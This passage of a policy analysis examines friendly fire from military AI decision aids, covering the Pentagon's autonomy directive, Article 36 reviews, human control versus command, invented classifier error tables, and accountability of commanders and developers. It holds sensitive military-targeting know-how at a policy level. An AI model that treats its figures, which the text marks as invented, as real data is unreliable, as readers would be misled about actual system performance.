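The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it excludes the scout robot and probably the planning tool. It is harder to say whether it covers the labelling software. If engineers build the software into the ship's weapon system, the directive's requirements for testing and a clear display apply. If the software runs on a separate server and sends its labels over a network, the Navy could argue that it is not part of a weapon, even though the crew would see the same labels on the same screen.

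#### How it treats friendly fire

The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which the Department of Defense defines as force used on anyone or anything that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The natural reading of this definition includes mistaken identity. Gettysburg's captain intended to hit the contact he fired at, but he thought it was a missile, and nobody meant to attack a Navy jet.

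Under the directive, human error and faulty interaction between people and machines are causes of failure, alongside software faults and jamming. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a shootdown from the directive by blaming the crew.

The directive aims for an "acceptable" level of risk and explicitly rejects reaching the lowest possible level by never firing. Commanders face the same trade-off between false and missed hostiles, and it is the right one to make. But the directive doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk, so if a crew in a trial fired at five friends in 1,000, one reviewer could pass the system and another could fail it while both followed the text.

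#### The 2026 revision

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it again within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

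The memorandum gives some idea of what the new version may contain. It calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", as well as rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention friendly fire. Its one sentence holding commanders accountable refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance and privacy, so it doesn't settle who is accountable for a mistaken shot.

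Outsiders can't judge how strictly the Pentagon applies its reviews. Michael Horowitz, who directed the office that receives the requests, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the office could not comment on particular weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard law clinic asked for transparent reviews and sparing use of waivers. They also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations.

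### Legal review and international positions

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain belongs to the protocol. The United States does not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result.

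This review offers only weak protection against friendly fire, because the law of war mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and generally does not forbid shooting a comrade by mistake. A classifier that misidentified one allied helicopter in ten could in theory pass the review if commanders could still use it without endangering civilians. A careful reviewer would still be alarmed, since software that mistakes a friendly helicopter for an enemy one could well make the same mistake with an air ambulance.

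Lawyers have not settled whether a decision aid counts as a means or method of warfare. The phrase is broader than "weapon", so a state can reasonably apply Article 36 to software that helps select targets. But a state that buys such software as an ordinary data service may never consider whether Article 36 applies.

Britain announced in 2022 that it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American wording, this leaves officials to decide what is appropriate for each system. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI also covers software that isn't part of a weapon.

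NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits the allies to lawful use, clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that does not work as intended. Each ally still approves its own equipment, so two allies could join the same operation with decision aids that had passed very different tests. Neither would then know how far to trust a label from the other's aid.

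At the United Nations, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 and decides by consensus. Hepworth and colleagues report that the group has replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026, but none is in force. The talks are about weapons that choose their own targets, so even a successful treaty might not cover most decision aids. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration that does cover decision support and calls for states to test it and train its users.

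#### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China's account was that the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", but it did not include Bessent's specific point about military decisions. The article also reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

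The commitment is hard to enforce because it is unwritten, and it is also vague. A commander who sets a weapon's limits one evening is "involved" in whatever it hits the next day, and so was the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado. Both governments could keep the promise as Bessent described it and still repeat that incident.

### Whether a software aid needs a weapon's review

The Pentagon's 2023 policy treats software that only gives advice more lightly than a weapon. The best argument for this is that advice can't hurt anyone until a person acts on it, and the law, the rules of engagement and the person's training already govern that act. It is also hard to know where else to draw the line. In discussing how to define AI, Hepworth and colleagues observe that software that only displays a shared picture still influences decisions, but that one could say the same of every piece of information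 a person assesses. If a label counted as part of a weapon because it influences the shot, a paper map and a weather report would count too.

Lighter rules also let engineers correct mistakes faster. If a ship's software drops replies from friendly forces, it needs repair within the month, and the crew is in more danger waiting for a committee to approve the fix than using an imperfect new version.

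The reply is that being free to reject advice helps little if a person has no means to judge it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, commissioned a study of these tools from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* highlights his point that software can merge several steps that people used to perform separately. One analyst would find a vehicle, another would identify it and a third would assess the threat, and each could notice a mistake. When one program does all of this, the only decision left to the last person is whether to trust the program.

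Contrary to the Pentagon's current rules, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking detection to attack should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should change to match. The aim is partly to get forces to organise and train around the software, not just to restrain its use. The case for this is strong. If the software marks a friendly platoon as enemy, any aircraft or missile that headquarters sends will hit the wrong place. The missiles themselves seldom cause friendly fire, so a review that examines each missile but ignores the software would miss this kind of error.

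Weapon reviews suit equipment with a fixed design and a known purpose, but a planning tool changes every few weeks, and Maven's users build some of its functions themselves. There is also too much software for senior officials to examine. If only a tenth of the 378 AI uses that GAO counted involved targeting, three busy senior officials would have to approve about 38 programs twice, and they would soon give each one as little scrutiny as a tired officer gives a strike.

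Noah Tan argued in Just Security in July 2026 that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than a complete overhaul, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Clearer terms would help, but they would not settle this dispute, because an aid can clearly meet the definition of semi-autonomous and still determine every shot in practice.

It would be better to settle this by measuring what crews do. In the invented trial described earlier, crews followed 10 of Classifier A's 50 wrong labels (20 per cent) and 18 of Classifier B's 20 (90 per cent). The human decision is a real safeguard with Classifier A, so the Pentagon's argument largely holds. With Classifier B, the label nearly always determines what the crew does, and the software should get the same scrutiny as a weapon's targeting system, whatever the purchasing documents call it.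 Officials could decide in advance what rate of following wrong labels would trigger that scrutiny, which would give every supplier a reason to show people the evidence behind a label.

One weakness of this test is that its result depends on the trial conditions. A crew may reject most wrong labels when it has three minutes but none when it has ten seconds, so reviewers would have to use the shortest time the crew will have to act in real operations.

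### Ten seconds to decide

"Meaningful human control" is the most common answer to what a person must contribute. The phrase has no agreed definition, but the ICRC says people who use decision support must be able to understand and challenge the output, check it against another source of information, and have enough time to deliberate.

Suppose a ship's decision aid marks a new contact "hostile, missile" at night, and the crew has ten seconds before it is too late to shoot. The operator needs perhaps three seconds to notice and read the label, and two to tell the captain. A last IFF query takes one second, and giving the order and pressing the button take another two, which leaves the captain two seconds to think.

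The captain is in control in the sense that nothing happens unless he gives the order, and the IFF query does check the contact against another source. But two seconds is too short for him to deliberate. If meaningful control requires deliberation about this particular contact, he can never fire in time to stop a real missile. But if his order alone is enough, he can approve the shot without thinking and still count as in control. The phrase "meaningful control" is useful in this case only if it includes decisions that people made before the contact appeared.

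The ICRC suggests designing these tools to work at human speed, and notes that armed forces have recognised slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. That is good advice for a headquarters attacking a building that will still be there in an hour, but on the ship the enemy's actions determine how much time the crew has to decide.

#### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes a person micromanaging a rather simple machine. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. The idea comes from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to work out how. Mission command goes back to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its general philosophy. A commander states the intent, assigns roles, sets rules and constraints, decides how much risk to accept, and monitors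 what happens.

This suits the ten-second case much better, because the hard thinking is done when there is time for it. During the afternoon, the captain can decide that the ship will fire on weak evidence at anything coming from the enemy coast, but only on strong evidence at anything in the lane that friendly jets use to land. At night, the crew only has to work out which rule applies.

But the Truman strike group already worked much this way, under command by negation, and the arrangement failed because the plan had not properly reached Gettysburg and nobody overruled the ship in time. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders and notice when those orders are out of date. Hepworth and colleagues list the principles of mission command and ask whether machines can meet them, and for several they answer "yes and no". At the captured bridge described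 earlier, a good lieutenant would disregard the outdated order to fire, but a robot would do so only if somebody had anticipated the problem.

"Command" is a better word than "control" for what people can contribute to a ten-second decision. But command gives little protection unless it sets limits that the machine will stay within. The commander also has to keep those limits up to date, which looks very much like control.

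#### Approval compared with limits

We can estimate how much each kind of human contribution is worth. The classifier from earlier flags 90 per cent of enemies and 5 per cent of friends. Among 1,000 contacts, of which 100 are enemies and 900 are friends, it would flag 90 enemies and 45 friends, so a third of its flags would be wrong.

If a person must approve each shot but sees only the flag, they cannot tell the 45 friends from the 90 enemies and can only trust the flag or guess. Rejecting one flag in 50 would then spare friends and enemies at the same rate.

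Now suppose the person has separate evidence, such as a list of returning aircraft, which clears 80 per cent of the wrongly flagged friends and mistakenly clears 5 per cent of the enemies. Alternatively, suppose nobody approves anything, but the commander has forbidden the system to fire into the landing lane, where 80 per cent of friends and 10 per cent of enemies fly. (All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the classifier and the person make mistakes equally often inside and outside the lane.)

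| Arrangement | Friends fired at | Enemies fired at |
|---|---|---|
| The system fires at everything it flags | 45 | 90 |
| A person approves each shot but sees only the flag | 44 | 88 |
| A person approves each shot with separate evidence | 9 | 86 |
| No approval, but no firing into the landing lane | 9 | 81 |
| Separate evidence and the landing-lane limit | 2 | 77 |

Approval on the flag alone saves one friend in 45, while the landing-lane limit saves 36 and takes up none of the ten seconds. Yet only the approval would satisfy a law that required a human decision before every shot.

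Limits on the system's fire also spare some enemies, and attackers can increase that number. If they learn to follow friendly jets home, so that half of them fly in the landing lane, the system will fire at only 45 enemies instead of 81. A commander therefore needs the authority to change the limit quickly. A person with separate evidence is still valuable for the contacts that the limit doesn't cover.

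Limits on place and time work even if the classifier is wrong, because the system needs only a clock and the contact's position. A limit on target type is weaker. "Fire only at missiles" would not have saved the Tornado, which Patriot had misclassified as a missile. A better version uses what the radar measures directly, such as speed and altitude. A rule against automatic fire at anything slower than 400 knots and higher than 1,000 feet would have excluded the leading jet near Gettysburg, which was at 300 knots and 2,000 feet. The rule would also exclude some slow attack drones. A person would have to decide whether to fire at those, but would usually have longer to decide because they are slow.

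### Who answers for a mistake

A friendly-fire death can leave no one held responsible even when everyone involved tells the truth. The operator can say that the decision aid labelled the target hostile, the commander that the aid had passed its tests, and the developer that the software met its specification.

The ICRC holds that people make the legal judgements about an attack, and that neither they nor their commanders can transfer the responsibility to a program. It adds that the way people interact with these tools may make it harder to hold an individual criminally responsible. Friendly fire is more likely to lead to a military inquiry and discipline, where the question is what each person could reasonably have known and done.

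An operator with ten seconds and one label to go on can know very little. It is fair to hold operators responsible for skipping a check they had time to make or ignoring evidence in front of them, but not to treat them as the final guarantee that the software is right. If a force puts a person in the loop mainly to have somebody to blame, that person protects only the institution.

More of the responsibility belongs to commanders, because they have more time. They set the limits, decide how many contacts one operator must handle, and choose whether to keep using equipment they know is faulty. The fleet commander accepted part of the blame for Gettysburg for much the same reasons. When a decision aid is used, somebody senior also has to accept its error rate in writing, for a stated place and mix of contacts, and should answer for the errors that rate made predictable.

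#### What a developer can be held to

Developers know things about their software that no commander can discover alone, such as which vehicles were missing from the training data. They should therefore disclose known weaknesses, report error rates honestly and tell users what each update changes.

American courts put little pressure on military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded them from many injury claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In 1992 an appeals court dismissed a case against the United States and companies involved in making the Aegis combat system, brought by relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The *Boyle* conditions are hard to apply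 to a learned classifier, because nobody can write a precise specification for how it will treat an aircraft it has never seen. But the condition about warnings gives developers a good reason to disclose known dangers in writing.

Developers and the Pentagon also disagree about who may set limits on use. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon policy behind the "any lawful use" terms offered to Anthropic. The company refused these terms, which would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In its June memorandum, the White House then told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

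There is a good safety argument for that rule. A crew that has learned to rely on an aid could die if the supplier switched it off during an attack, and an unannounced update could suddenly change the kinds of mistakes the aid makes. But a developer may also be the first to learn that a model has begun to misidentify an ally's aircraft, and the rule stops it from withdrawing the model on its own. Contracts should therefore require the developer to warn the military within hours and a named officer to decide, also within hours, whether to keep using the software. Once the officer has the warning, responsibility for the next error shifts largely to the government.

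### What each of the four systems needs

The table shows who should do what for the systems in the opening example. Much of the armed robot's column follows Directive 3000.09. The other columns are mostly recommendations, since the directive does not cover the scout robot and may not cover either kind of software.

| | Labelling software | Planning tool | Scout robot | Armed robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
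| Approve beforehand | The error rate of crew and software together, and the places where the rate applies | Its data sources, its checks for friendly troops, and any function that users build | Its routes, its behaviour on loss of link, and how it reports its position | The same as for the scout, plus a legal review and limits on place, time and target |
| See during use | The reason for each label and any fault in the data behind it | The age and source of each target record, and units that have stopped reporting | Where it is, and how uncertain that position is | The same, plus where the gun points and what the robot currently has permission to do |
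| Stop during use | The label, without losing the radar picture | A target on every screen, and an order already on its way | Its movement, and reports that rest on a wrong position | Its movement and its gun, separately |
| Record | What the screen showed, the software version, and whether the crew agreed | Who added, changed and approved each target | Its estimated position, and later its true one | Every permission, command and shot, with the video |
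| Who answers for an error | The officer who accepted the error rate, and the captain for the shot | The keeper of the record, and the officer who approved the strike | The unit commander for where it went, and whoever fired on its report | The commander who set the limits, and the operator for choices within them |

The labelling software needs an off switch that leaves the crew better informed than before. Turning the software off should remove the word "hostile" but keep each track on the screen, with its speed, height and IFF result. If the tracks disappeared too, no captain would dare to turn it off in a fight.

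With the planning tool, a dangerous mistake can happen long before anyone proposes a strike. When an analyst adds a bunker to the database, somebody may act on that entry years later, as the reports about the school at Minab suggest. Each record therefore needs a named person responsible for it and an expiry date, after which the software stops offering it as a target until somebody has checked it again. These checks take a lot of work, which a headquarters can reduce by giving buildings later expiry dates than vehicles.

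Artillery may fire on a position that a scout robot reports, so the robot's navigation needs almost as much testing as that of the armed version, even though the scout looks harmless and the rules cover it least. An officer deciding whether to fire on its report should be able to see, for example, that the robot lost its satellite signal two kilometres earlier.

Separate controls for the armed robot's movement and fire matter because stopping both is sometimes the wrong response. A robot that halts on a road under fire can trap the vehicles behind it. With separate controls, an operator who doubts the target can lock the gun and keep the robot moving.

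#### Who checks the owners

The Pentagon is about to put senior leaders in charge of its robots. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to top leaders. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new four-star command to begin operating. The command's mission is to build uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

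A single command could reduce friendly fire by giving every service's drones the same transponders and making them behave the same way when they lose their communications link. But an organisation that exists to field drones quickly should not also decide whether they are safe enough. Under the 2023 directive, the three officials who approve autonomous weapons are outside such a command. When the revised directive is published, the most important thing to check will probably be whether it keeps them outside.

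Software has many owners and weaker checks. In October, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum meant to resolve problems with responsible AI. EconoTimes reports that in GAO's survey of ten AI uses, four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI.
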